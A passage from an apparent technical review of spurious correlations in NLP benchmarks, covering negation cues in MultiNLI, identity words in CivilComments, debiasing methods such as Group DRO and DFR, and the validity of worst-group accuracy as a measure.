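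His argument makes negation an awkward choice for a benchmark. The words "isn't" and "great" are both usually informative, and changing either one changes the sentiment, so calling only the negation spurious requires some further reason. For MultiNLI, that reason is the evidence that crowdworkers used negation as a quick way to contradict a premise. But that evidence concerns how often negation occurs with a label, and a classifier still has to take the word into account.

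### Irrelevant features and necessary features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, replace the single category with two probabilities. Let $Y(X_i = x_i)$ be the label a text would have if feature $i$ had the value $x_i$, and let $x_{-i}$ be the rest of the text. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an example would lose its label if the feature changed:

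$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \;\big|\; X_i = x_i,\, X_{-i} = x_{-i},\, Y = y\big).$$

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an example with another label would gain this one if someone added the feature:

$$\text{PS} = P\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \;\big|\; X_i \neq x_i,\, X_{-i} = x_{-i},\, Y \neq y\big).$$

Averaging over texts gives one pair of numbers for each feature and label.

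The review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" would still be positive with another director's name, so the name is unnecessary for the positive label. Adding "Spielberg" to a negative review leaves it negative, so the name is also insufficient. Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant, and a model should ignore them.

The hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise about a differential that compounds to a hefty sum. Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so the word is necessary here. It is not sufficient in general. Adding "not" to an entailed hypothesis usually produces a contradiction, but if the premise gives no information about a man's job, "he is not a lawyer" is as neutral as "he is a lawyer". Joshi and colleagues class negation as low in sufficiency. MultiNLI has about as many neutral pairs as entailed ones, so its sufficiency seems to me more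 likely to be near one half than near zero.

To estimate necessity, they had a language model replace the feature in 20 sampled examples and then relabelled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for punctuation. The sample is small, but the gap between punctuation and the other two is too wide to be due to chance.

Joshi and colleagues then tested what debiasing does to each kind of feature. Their irrelevant feature was "!!" at the end of MultiNLI hypotheses, which they added or removed until a quarter of the pairs had it and 90% of those pairs were labeled neutral. The main necessary feature was word overlap.

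In one experiment, RoBERTa was trained on one group of sentence pairs and tested on another, with the labels balanced within each group. A model trained only on pairs with "!!" did about as well on pairs without it, and vice versa. A model trained only on pairs with high word overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailed ones, although overlap did not predict the label in training. High-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different kinds of knowledge. Recognising that "the whole week" means "the entire week" takes knowledge of vocabulary, while inferring that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place takes knowledge of the world.

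Another experiment used iterative null-space projection (INLP), which repeatedly removes from a model's internal representation whatever a linear classifier can use to detect a feature. Removing punctuation hardly affected accuracy on the task. Removing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the pairs that break the correlation. Removing negation left accuracy steady for longer, but then it fell suddenly.

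They also measured how easily a linear classifier could recover each feature after different kinds of training. The table gives a compression score, which is higher when the feature is easier to recover.

| Training method | Negation | Word overlap | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling to balanced groups | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
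| Debiased focal loss | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |

Subsampling and Group DRO made punctuation much harder to recover from the model's representation, but no method did this for negation or overlap. A model that has to tell "not good" from "good" will represent whether "not" was there, so finding negation in the representation does not show that debiasing failed.

### Too little balancing and too much

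Schwartz and Stanovsky argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing every word across labels can't solve the problem of spurious correlations. In their smallest example, the training data label "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. The data are balanced because each word appears once with each label. A model can still memorise the four pairs without learning what "not" does, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

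Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding examples in which "very good" is negative, which would remove the useful signal from the data. If every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is balanced, a model has nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove the harmful correlations and keep the useful ones. They also accept that partial balancing often helps models generalise.

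They doubt that such a balance would be desirable. When a text doesn't say otherwise, readers assume what is usually true, for example that people are happy to receive a gift. A model trained on data without such regularities could not make these assumptions. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where a default assumption can do harm. For other cases, they suggest richer training examples, with more negation and sarcasm, and models that can decline to answer. They gave a sentiment classifier a sentence whose author was greatly surprised by a film, with no indication of whether the surprise was pleasant, and it predicted "positive" with 99.99% confidence.

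Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried balancing on a large scale by searching for a weight for each training example that would make thousands of words uninformative about the label at once. The table shows how far, on average, the label shares among examples with a given word or word pair were from the target shares or the shares in the whole dataset, in percentage points. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP whether two questions are duplicates.

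| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| QNLI | 4.2 | 1.2 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| QQP | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| MultiNLI | 2.2 | 8.4 | not measured | not measured |

On three datasets, single words became less informative and pairs of adjacent words became more informative, much as the toy example suggests. On MultiNLI, the attempt did not make even single words less informative. The average word in MultiNLI was already nearly uninformative, so the strong correlation of the four negation words is unusual for that dataset.

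Serrano and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the weighted data and compared its accuracy on examples where a word had its usual label and examples where the word did not. On SNLI and QQP, the model was still more accurate on the usual cases, with p-values of at most 0.000012. Models trained from scratch showed the same pattern, so pre-training can't be the only cause. The p-values show that a gap remained but don't measure its size, and part of it may come from examples that are harder or mislabeled. Another likely reason is that reweighting gives the model no new examples of the unusual cases.

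Adding hand-edited examples to a dataset can remove correlations between single words and labels, depending on how often the edits change the label. Gardner and colleagues derive, under strong independence assumptions, that edits remove these correlations if they change the label about half of the time. In one set of edited yes/no questions, the typical word came with a changed label in 43% of cases, and few correlations remained. In a set of edited film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and single words were about as informative about the label as before.

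### Amplifying the biases instead

Reif and Schwartz (2023, *Fighting Bias with Bias*) draw the opposite practical conclusion from the failure of balancing. They argue that if subtle correlations always survive filtering, then filtering only makes them harder to see. They propose strengthening the correlations in the training data by removing the examples that go against them, and testing the model only on such examples. They intend this as a way to evaluate models and advise against deliberately collecting biased data.

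The method doesn't require a list of cue words. The version with the largest effect groups examples by their representations in a trained model and counts an example as an exception if its label is in the minority in its group. Removing the exceptions left 79% of the training data in MultiNLI and 82% in QQP. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-large on the exceptions in the test data.

| Training data | MultiNLI | QQP |
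|---|---|---|
| All | 71.9% | 73.5% |
| Random subset, same size as without exceptions | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| Without exceptions | 50.5% | 31.3% |
| Without exceptions, less weight on easy examples | 50.7% | 33.1% |
| Without exceptions, only the most ambiguous third | 51.4% | 32.5% |

The smaller training set can't explain the drop, since models trained on a random subset of that size did almost as well as those trained on all the data. On the ordinary test sets, models trained without exceptions lost only 2 to 4 points, so they had learned most of each task. Restoring a fifth of the exceptions closed about half of the gap. Further gains came slowly, and even with 70% of the exceptions restored, accuracy was lower than with the full data.

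The two debiasing methods in the last rows barely helped. This is expected, because they work by shifting weight between training examples, and there were hardly any exceptions left to give more weight to. The result does show that such methods depend on exceptions, which the usual benchmarks can't reveal because their training data always include some.

The test is severe, and a low score on it is hard to interpret. Training data with no exceptions to the shortcut fit both the shortcut and the intended rule, so nothing in the data can correct a model that learns the shortcut. QQP has only two labels, so 31.3% is below what random guessing would score, which suggests that the model applied the majority pattern consistently. As with Gururangan and colleagues' hard pairs, the score can't show which pattern the model relied on.

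### What worst-group accuracy requires of a model

These are objections to making a model ignore negation, which worst-group accuracy doesn't require, because it depends only on how many answers are right in each group. A model that always understood negation could score 100% in all six MultiNLI groups, while one that ignored it would do badly on contradictions with a negation word, most of which stop being contradictions when that word is replaced. Group DRO doesn't make a model ignore negation either, since Joshi and colleagues found the word slightly easier to recover after Group DRO than after ordinary training.

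Eisenstein lists worst-group metrics among the ways to test whether predictions are invariant to a feature. For negation, that claim is too strong. Such a metric could at most reward equal accuracy with and without a negation word, and a model can score well even if the two accuracies differ, because the groups may differ in difficulty.

The reply is weaker when a feature is evidence about the label without being essential to it. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, studied film reviews that contain a numerical rating such as "8/10". A rating can mislead, as when a negative review includes a high number, but it helps when the prose is ambiguous. They estimated how much a high rating changes the probability of a positive label when the rest of the text stays the same, and used this estimate to adjust the rating's influence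 rather than remove it. To do this, they made copies of reviews with the rating added or removed, labeled the copies according to the estimate, and added them to the training data. For comparison, they also set the effect to zero.

| Training method | Overall accuracy | Lowest group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 5.8% |
| Estimated effect | 89.4% | 15.3% |
| Effect set to zero | 89.3% | 33.3% |
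| Group DRO | 82.3% | 55.6% |
| INLP | 58.8% | 49.8% |
| Subsampling to balanced groups | 77.5% | 65.1% |
| Rating deleted from the text | 78.7% | 69.3% |

Deleting the rating gave the best worst-group accuracy, with subsampling about 4 points behind, but each method lowered overall accuracy by at least 10 points. Judging by the reported percentages, there were only about 63 negative reviews with a high rating and 77 positive ones without, so the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Their gains over ordinary training are far too large to be. Worst-group accuracy can therefore be higher for a model that ignores useful information. Ignoring ratings is a sensible precaution if they might stop matching the reviews when the model is used, but otherwise it is a loss. Overall accuracy shows that loss, so papers should always report it alongside worst-group accuracy.

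### When training enforces invariance

A method that enforces invariance during training can cause the harm that the metric alone does not. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state the strict requirement as

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')),$$

where $X(z)$ is the text as it would have been if the attribute $Z$ had the value $z$, and $f$ is the model's prediction. Real datasets don't contain both versions of a text, so they derive two weaker conditions that a developer can check and penalise. The marginal condition is that predictions have the same distribution with and without the attribute. The conditional one is that this holds among examples with the same correct label.

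In MultiNLI, contradictions make up 76% of the pairs with a negation word and 30% of the others, so a perfect classifier violates the marginal condition. A model that meets this condition and labels every pair without negation correctly can call only 30% of the pairs with negation contradictions, so it can correctly label at most about 40% of the contradictions among them. A perfect classifier does meet the conditional condition, because it gives all examples with the same label the same answer.

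The experiments of Veitch and colleagues are consistent with this. On MultiNLI, the conditional penalty greatly improved BERT's worst-group accuracy and slightly lowered its overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement over ordinary training. At high settings of the conditional penalty, however, the model gave every pair the same label, which satisfies the condition perfectly but resulted in a worst-group accuracy of zero.

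They justify the conditional penalty by the fact that the label came before the sentence. MultiNLI's workers wrote each sentence to fit a given label, so the relevant change is in how the worker expresses a contradiction. Instead of "The differential will not grow", the worker might have written "The differential will shrink". A model should give both the same answer, so invariance to that choice does no harm. But a model that was invariant to deleting "not" from the finished sentence would make serious errors, because the deletion reverses the sentence's meaning. Whether an attribute is safe to ignore therefore depends on which change one has in mind.

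So the reply covers the metric and Group DRO, as well as penalties that compare only examples with the same label, provided they are not too strong. Park and colleagues' method compares examples this way, and its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was no lower than Group DRO's. The reply doesn't cover INLP or the marginal penalty, which act on the feature whatever the correct label is. Veitch and colleagues prove that even with same-label penalties, the best invariant model can leave out information that would be useful in every setting, unless the correlation is purely spurious. By Joshi and colleagues' estimate of necessity, the correlation with negation is not purely spurious. To check for damage, a developer who uses such a penalty could test the model on pairs of hypotheses that differ only in the word "not" and see whether its answer changes when the correct label does.

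## Do the text benchmarks measure reliance on a spurious correlation?

A low worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI or CivilComments could come from a spurious correlation, from rare groups or from rare labels. Recent studies of which it is conflict less than they seem to, because they used different methods. Yang and colleagues counted examples, and they classify neither dataset as a case of spurious correlation. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared training methods and conclude that MultiNLI is not a valid test of spurious correlation. Ravuru and Srivastava, who developed the *UNMASK* method for finding spurious cues, edited texts and report that BERT relies on negation words.

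### Why the counts put MultiNLI under attribute imbalance

Yang and colleagues class MultiNLI under attribute imbalance and CivilComments under attribute and class imbalance. The attributes can still correlate with the labels, and Yang and colleagues describe negation as "highly correlated" with contradiction. Their classification is relative, because they measure how much of each type of shift a dataset has compared with the other datasets. The table gives their figures for the two text datasets and for the four image datasets, which they class under spurious correlation. The image datasets show birds on land or water, cats and dogs indoors or outdoors (MetaShift), celebrities' hair colour (CelebA), and chest X-rays from two hospitals (CXRMultisite). The entropies are normalised, so an entropy of one means that all values are equally common.

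| Dataset | Mutual information | Normalised | Cramér's V | Entropy, attribute | Entropy, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| MetaShift | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| CXRMultisite | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| MultiNLI | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| CivilComments | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

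MultiNLI has the lowest attribute entropy in the table and almost perfectly balanced labels, so attribute imbalance is the obvious category for it. In CivilComments, the eight identities are only mildly imbalanced (attribute entropy 0.93). The label imbalance is much clearer, since about 17% of the comments in this version are toxic.

The boundary of the spurious-correlation category is less clear. MultiNLI has the same mutual information between attribute and label as CXRMultisite, a dataset built to contain a spurious correlation, with 90% of its pneumonia cases from one hospital and 90% of its healthy patients from the other. Their normalised scores differ because normalising divides by the average entropy of attribute and label, which is about 0.68 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for MultiNLI and 0.22 for CXRMultisite, where pneumonia is very rare. MultiNLI's normalised score is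 therefore about a third of CXRMultisite's, largely because MultiNLI has three balanced labels.

### Whether the measure misses a rare cue

The group counts that Zhou and colleagues give for MultiNLI show where its low score comes from. Mutual information can be written as an average over attribute values:

$$I(A;Y) = \sum_a P(a) \sum_y P(y \mid a)\,\ln\frac{P(y \mid a)}{P(y)}.$$

The inner sum is the amount that one attribute value reveals about the label. For pairs with a negation word, 76.2% of which are contradictions, it is

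$$0.762 \ln\frac{0.762}{0.334} + 0.135 \ln\frac{0.135}{0.332} + 0.103 \ln\frac{0.103}{0.334} \approx 0.385.$$

For pairs without a negation word, the label shares are close to those of the whole dataset, so the inner sum is only 0.0025. Negation words occur in 7.2% of the pairs, so the total is 0.072 × 0.385 + 0.928 × 0.0025, or about 0.030 nats. Normalising this gives 0.04, the value Yang and colleagues report.

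A stronger correlation would hardly have changed the classification. If all 14,834 negated pairs were contradictions and the label totals stayed the same, the mutual information would be 0.085 nats and the normalised score 0.12. Negation would then always indicate contradiction, but its score would be about the same as that of gender for hair colour in CelebA, where three quarters of the women are not blond.

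The odds ratio depends much less on how common a cue is. It divides the odds of a label when the cue is present by the odds when it is absent. By Zhou and colleagues' counts, a negation word multiplies the odds of contradiction in MultiNLI by 7.4, while being a woman rather than a man multiplies the odds of blond hair in CelebA by 15.4. The correlation in MultiNLI is weaker by a factor of about two on this measure. The normalised scores of 0.04 and 0.11 might make the difference look much larger, because one of them has a ceiling of 0.12.

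Mutual information is a reasonable measure of how much a cue matters across a whole dataset, but it hides strong, rare correlations that matter for predicting worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy can depend on a tiny part of the data. In the MultiNLI training set, only 1.7% of pairs have a negation word that points to the wrong label.

The classification also affects conclusions about remedies. Yang and colleagues found that existing methods help against spurious correlation and class imbalance but do little against attribute imbalance. In their main comparison, they withheld the attributes from every method. Group DRO then treats each label as a group, and this changes little on MultiNLI because its labels are equally common. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy there was 64.1%, compared with 66.4% for ERM. On CelebA, this version of Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to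 68.3%, probably because the smallest group, blond men, has the rarer label. When Yang and colleagues supplied the negation groups on MultiNLI, Group DRO reached 76.0% and ERM reached 66.8%.

That nine-point gain is hard to explain by rarity alone, since reweighting adds no new examples of a rare attribute. The lack of progress on MultiNLI in the main comparison seems to come mostly from hiding the negation labels.

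### Comparing how benchmarks rank methods

Bell and colleagues started from the practical problem that benchmarks disagree about which method is best. In Yang and colleagues' published results, deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only a network's last layer on balanced groups, came first on the bird photographs but second to last on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in six contexts.

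Some of this disagreement may be noise. NICO++ has only 50 test photographs for each combination of object and context. The worst-group accuracy averaged 37.8% across methods, and an accuracy at that level measured on 50 photographs has a standard error of about seven points, which is larger than the standard deviation of 5.8 points between methods. The ranking on the birds also changed when Bell and colleagues ran the experiments themselves, with a different method coming first.

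They propose three requirements for a benchmark of spurious correlation. Ordinary training should leave some groups with much lower accuracy than others (ERM failure). Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies (discriminative power). The benchmark should also rank methods much as similar benchmarks do and differently from dissimilar ones, which social scientists call convergent validity.

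Testing the last requirement takes a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues argue that mutual information won't do, because it ignores how easily a model can learn the attribute and the intended task. If random noise replaced the backgrounds of the bird photographs, no model could use them as a cue, but the mutual information between the background labels and the birds would stay the same. They instead train one model in the ordinary way and another with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. Their statistic compares how well the two models predict the labels in the worst test group:

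$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

A high $K$ means that reweighting helps a lot on the worst group, and Bell and colleagues take this as a sign that the spurious correlation makes the task harder. When $K$ is zero, reweighting makes no difference, and when $K$ is negative, reweighting does harm. In their checks, $K$ rose when they strengthened the correlation between bird and background or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

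For each pair of benchmarks, they then calculated how closely the methods' worst-group accuracies agreed and how much the values of $K$ differed. For a valid benchmark, agreement should fall as the difference in $K$ grows. The convergent validity score is the rate of that fall, so a score near zero means that agreement is unrelated to the difference in $K$.

| Benchmark | K | Standard deviation between groups, ERM | Standard deviation between methods | Convergent validity |
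|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

MultiNLI meets the first two requirements, because ordinary training produces a clear gap between its groups and methods differ in how well they close it. But it fails on convergent validity, and Bell and colleagues conclude that it is not a meaningful test of methods against spurious correlation. They are criticizing this use of MultiNLI, which its makers never intended.

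CivilComments meets all three requirements, but there is no other valid text benchmark to compare it with. Bell and colleagues rejected MultiNLI, the only other candidate. They also point out that $K$ depends on the model, so a value for BERT is not comparable with one for ResNet-50, the image network they used. They therefore left CivilComments out when they tested whether $K$ can help developers choose a method.

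But the same objection applies to the convergent validity scores. Almost every comparison behind MultiNLI's score of −0.04 and CivilComments' score of 0.30 is between a value of $K$ from BERT and one from ResNet-50. If such comparisons are meaningless, the scores are equally weak as evidence against MultiNLI and for CivilComments.

### What K responds to

MultiNLI's negative $K$ shows that reweighting didn't help, but BERT may still rely on negation, because reweighting can fail to remove a model's reliance on a cue. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on MultiNLI, sampling the groups equally also failed, while Group DRO with early stopping worked. Bell and colleagues' best result on MultiNLI, 75.6%, also came from Group DRO.

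They did recompute $K$ with Group DRO instead of reweighting, and the two versions had a correlation of 0.97 across all their datasets, but a single dataset could still deviate. They also found that $K$ changed little with the learning rate and batch size, but they didn't include MultiNLI in that check. This could matter because the only learning rate they give for the two models used to compute $K$ is 0.001. That is a hundred times the default that Yang and colleagues used for BERT, and fine-tuning BERT at such a high rate often fails.

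A high $K$ is ambiguous too, because weighting by group size also balances the labels. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays grouped by the patients' race and gender, Yang and colleagues found almost no association between these attributes and the diagnosis (Cramér's V of 0.03), but the labels are imbalanced by about nine to one. CheXpert's $K$ is 1.35, slightly higher than that of the bird photographs, whose Cramér's V is 0.87. So $K$ seems to rise with class imbalance as well as with spurious correlation. CivilComments has imbalanced labels and a Cramér's V of 0.19, so its $K$ of 1.00 could come mostly from the rarity of toxic comments.

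The statistic also requires an accurate group label for every training example. When Bell and colleagues flipped some of the background labels at random, $K$ became less able to detect the correlation. This is a particular concern for attributes inferred by software, such as a writer's dialect.

### Removing a cue from the text

Neither the counts nor the rankings reveal what a trained model does with a negation word. Ravuru and Srivastava test this by removing the word and checking whether the prediction changes. Their pipeline also finds the cues by itself, in these steps:

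1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o repairs it if not. The pipeline then merges near-duplicates, which reduced 625 proposals for MultiNLI to 172.
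3. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision go forward.
4. A screening step looks at examples that contain the cue but have a different label. The cue passes if the model predicts the cue's usual label more often for them than for examples without the cue.
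5. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the old label.
6. The cue counts as confirmed if the model's probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

For MultiNLI, the pipeline confirmed nine of the ten cues on BERT and six on RoBERTa, and the results were the same in all three training runs. The table shows five of the cues.

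| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change in probability, BERT | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "Is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 points | BERT |
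| "Always" or similar in premise, "never" or similar in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 points | Neither |

The negation cue has a lower odds ratio than the 7.4 calculated above because the pipeline's list also includes "not" and contractions such as "don't", which are more common and less closely tied to contradiction.

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. The evidence is weak. The average change was almost the same as for negation in general, but the test had only 27 pairs and, by their estimate, a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

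These edits should leave the correct label unchanged, unlike deleting "not". In one example, the hypothesis says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because no one knows this style. The rewritten version says that the temples cannot use the form because the style is unknown. It still contradicts the premise and contains a negation, but it uses none of the listed words. A model that judged the pair by its meaning should be as confident as before, so a drop in confidence suggests that the model relied on particular words.

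The size of the fall is less certain. A reviewer checked 50 of the edited pairs and judged that 45 had clearly kept their label. The other five were borderline, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If a tenth of the edited contradictions had become neutral, even a perfect model's average probability for contradiction would fall by about ten points, more than the 7.9 measured for negation. Borderline changes probably have a much smaller effect, but they could account for part of the fall. The pipeline also removes several cues at once when they occur together, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat each figure as an upper bound on what a single cue contributes.

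Two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, provide a check on the pipeline. In these reviews, it found words such as "terrible" and "excellent", with average odds ratios of about 5. It had enough examples to test five of these cues on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, and it confirmed none. The average change in probability was less than one point. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier should detect. When they applied several debiasing methods to the IMDB cues anyway, most of the methods hardly changed accuracy on IMDB.

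BERT may still use the word "terrible" despite this result. The edited review must express the same negative opinion in other words, and a typical IMDB review is over 200 words long and contains many other signs of its sentiment. The edits therefore test whether a model needs particular words when the meaning is available elsewhere. The experiment covered only one training run of one model, but the contrast with MultiNLI makes it less likely that rewriting would have lowered the model's confidence regardless of what was changed.

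### Toxicity without demographic labels

On CivilComments, the pipeline confirmed all ten of its cues on both models. Seven concern religion, race, sexual orientation or social issues such as racism. Six of these seven contain words for identities that the benchmark tracks, and together they cover all eight identities except "male" and "female". The other three cues are insults, interjections and frequent use of "you".

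Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", along with any other cues present, had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points. But an insult is often what makes a comment toxic. The edits can show that a model relies on a word, but not whether it should, which depends on the task.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the cues to form groups for DFR, so nobody had to label the comments by identity. Worst-group accuracy over the benchmark's usual 16 groups rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier researchers reached with hand-labelled groups.

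A comparison in the same paper weakens the evidence that reliance on identity words caused the low accuracy, and suggests another cause. The researchers also formed groups from the ten single words most associated with a label, all of which were insults. DFR with these groups reached 64.8%, and 68.2% when the candidate words first had to pass the pipeline's statistical test. Cues chosen from single words were thus enough to produce most of the gain. DFR's groups contain equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments whatever the cue, so balancing the labels may explain much of the improvement. Koh and colleagues had reached 69.2% with DistilBERT by balancing the labels alone.

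Another result suggests that a model can score lower on the benchmark because it relies less on identity. Ravuru and Srivastava tried their pipeline's cues with product of experts, a method that trains a simple model on the cues alone so that the main model learns what the cues don't explain. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 69.3% when the cues were insults. Compared with the average of three simpler ways of choosing cues, the pipeline's cues made the model more accurate on non-toxic comments about each of the eight identities and less accurate on toxic ones. Ravuru and Srivastava's explanation is that the model had become less likely to treat a mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity, so it raised fewer false alarms and missed more toxic comments. Average accuracy over the 16 groups was nearly the same, but the worst group for ordinary training consists of toxic comments,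 so worst-group accuracy reflected the extra misses and not the reduction in false alarms.

The two text benchmarks also favour different methods. The table gives BERT's worst-group accuracy for both.

| Training method | MultiNLI, negation groups | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| DFR, last layer only | 37.9% | 71.8% |
| DFR, whole network | 68.6% | 67.0% |
| Product of experts, with reweighting | 73.2% | 64.7% |
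| Park and colleagues' method | 73.9% | 67.1% |

The worst MultiNLI group has only 87 test pairs here, so its accuracy has a standard error of about five points and the order of the two best methods is uncertain. The reversal for DFR is far too large to be noise. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the cues in MultiNLI are spread over three labels and that retraining the last layer isn't flexible enough to handle them, while the cues in CivilComments all point to toxicity. Class imbalance is a simpler explanation for part of the difference. Retraining the last layer can easily correct a tendency to predict "not toxic" too often, and MultiNLI has no such tendency to correct. Under either explanation, a method's score on one of these benchmarks is a poor guide to its score on the other.

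The pipeline can find only causes that a line of code can detect in a text. Ravuru and Srivastava name class imbalance, topic, style and subtler features of meaning as causes it cannot detect. Its statistical test also excludes rare attributes that have no association with the label, and it cannot find attributes that are absent from the training data. Differences between annotators' rules may not show in the text. The pipeline therefore covers only one of Yang and colleagues' four types of shift, spurious correlation. Even if it reports that a model uses a cue, rarity or ambiguous labels may cause most of the errors in the worst group.

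### Attributing a gap to a cause

Even for negation, showing that BERT uses the cue does not establish that the cue explains its worst-group accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava drew the pairs for their edits from contradictions, where the cue points to the right answer, but the low accuracy is on neutral and entailed pairs with a negation word. The screening step included those pairs, and both models classified them as contradictions more often than pairs without the cue. But the pairs could also differ in other ways, such as being harder to judge.

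A more direct test would change the training data one factor at a time. Removing about 9,500 of the 11,303 contradictions with a negation word would make the three labels equally common among negated pairs. Removing about 9,500 neutral and 9,500 entailed pairs without negation would keep the labels balanced overall. The training set would still have every neutral pair with a negation word, but negation would become rarer, falling from 7.2% to 3% of the pairs. If accuracy on neutral pairs with negation rose, the correlation must have been lowering it. A separate test could measure the effect of rarity by halving the number of negated pairs with each label, which leaves the correlation the same. The benchmark's test set has about 1,200 neutral pairs with a negation word, enough to detect a five-point difference in accuracy between two models.

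Researchers could then edit examples to measure how many individual errors the cue causes. They would rewrite the neutral pairs that a model misclassifies as contradictions, removing the listed negation words, and have several people check that the pairs are still neutral. They would also need a second rewrite of each pair that keeps the negation word, because any change to a sentence can alter a prediction. They could attribute an error to the negation word if the model corrects it only in the version without that word.

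Part of the gap may also come from ambiguous labels. If five people labelled each neutral pair that contains a negation word, their agreement rate would give a rough estimate of the accuracy a model could reach.

Researchers could train on four versions of CivilComments of the same size, with toxic comments either rare or common and the association between identity and toxicity either present or absent. They should report misses and false alarms separately for each identity, because worst-group accuracy can fall when a model stops treating identity as a sign of toxicity.

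## Do gains on the named groups extend to other groups?

A method that raises worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI's negation groups makes the model more robust to changes in how common those groups are. It may or may not help with sentence pairs that share many words, or with negated sentences about an unfamiliar subject. Researchers have tested these other cases less often than the named groups. For text, the results suggest that gains on one group carry over to another when the model fails on both groups for the same reason, often because they share a label.

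### What a worst-group score guarantees

Let $e_g$ be a model's error on group $g$ and $\beta_g$ the group's share in use. Then

$$\text{error in use} = \sum_g \beta_g\, e_g \;\le\; \Big(\max_g e_g\Big) \sum_g \beta_g = \max_g e_g.$$

The inequality always holds, but the first equality assumes, like the mixture formula, that the content of each group stays the same.

Suppose a model is right on 80% of neutral pairs with a negation word. A tenth of these pairs might concern legal matters, and the model might be right on 35% of those and 85% of the rest (0.1 × 35% + 0.9 × 85% = 80%). If legal pairs come to make up half of the group, accuracy on the group falls to 60%. It could fall further, since a model with 80% accuracy on the group could be wrong on every pair in a fifth of it.

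There is still a weaker guarantee that a group's error grows by at most a factor of $k$ if no kind of example inside the group becomes more than $k$ times as common. An error of 20% can therefore rise to at most 40% if no kind of example more than doubles in frequency. In the earlier example, the legal pairs become five times as common, so the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. For a model with an error of 2%, the same change could raise the error to at most 10%.

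Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, produced such a change in the celebrity photographs. Within the smallest group, blond men, they kept only those without glasses for training and only those with glasses for testing. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on the original data and 59.8% on the altered data. Average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4% because the group is so small.

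The alteration also made glasses a cue for non-blond hair among men, because no man with glasses in the new training data is blond. Some of the 30-point drop may come from that cue. A milder change to the bird photographs led to a much smaller drop. When the smallest training group contained only waterfowl and that group's test data contained only seabirds, Group DRO scored 91.7%, compared with 94.1% on the original data with some wrong labels corrected.

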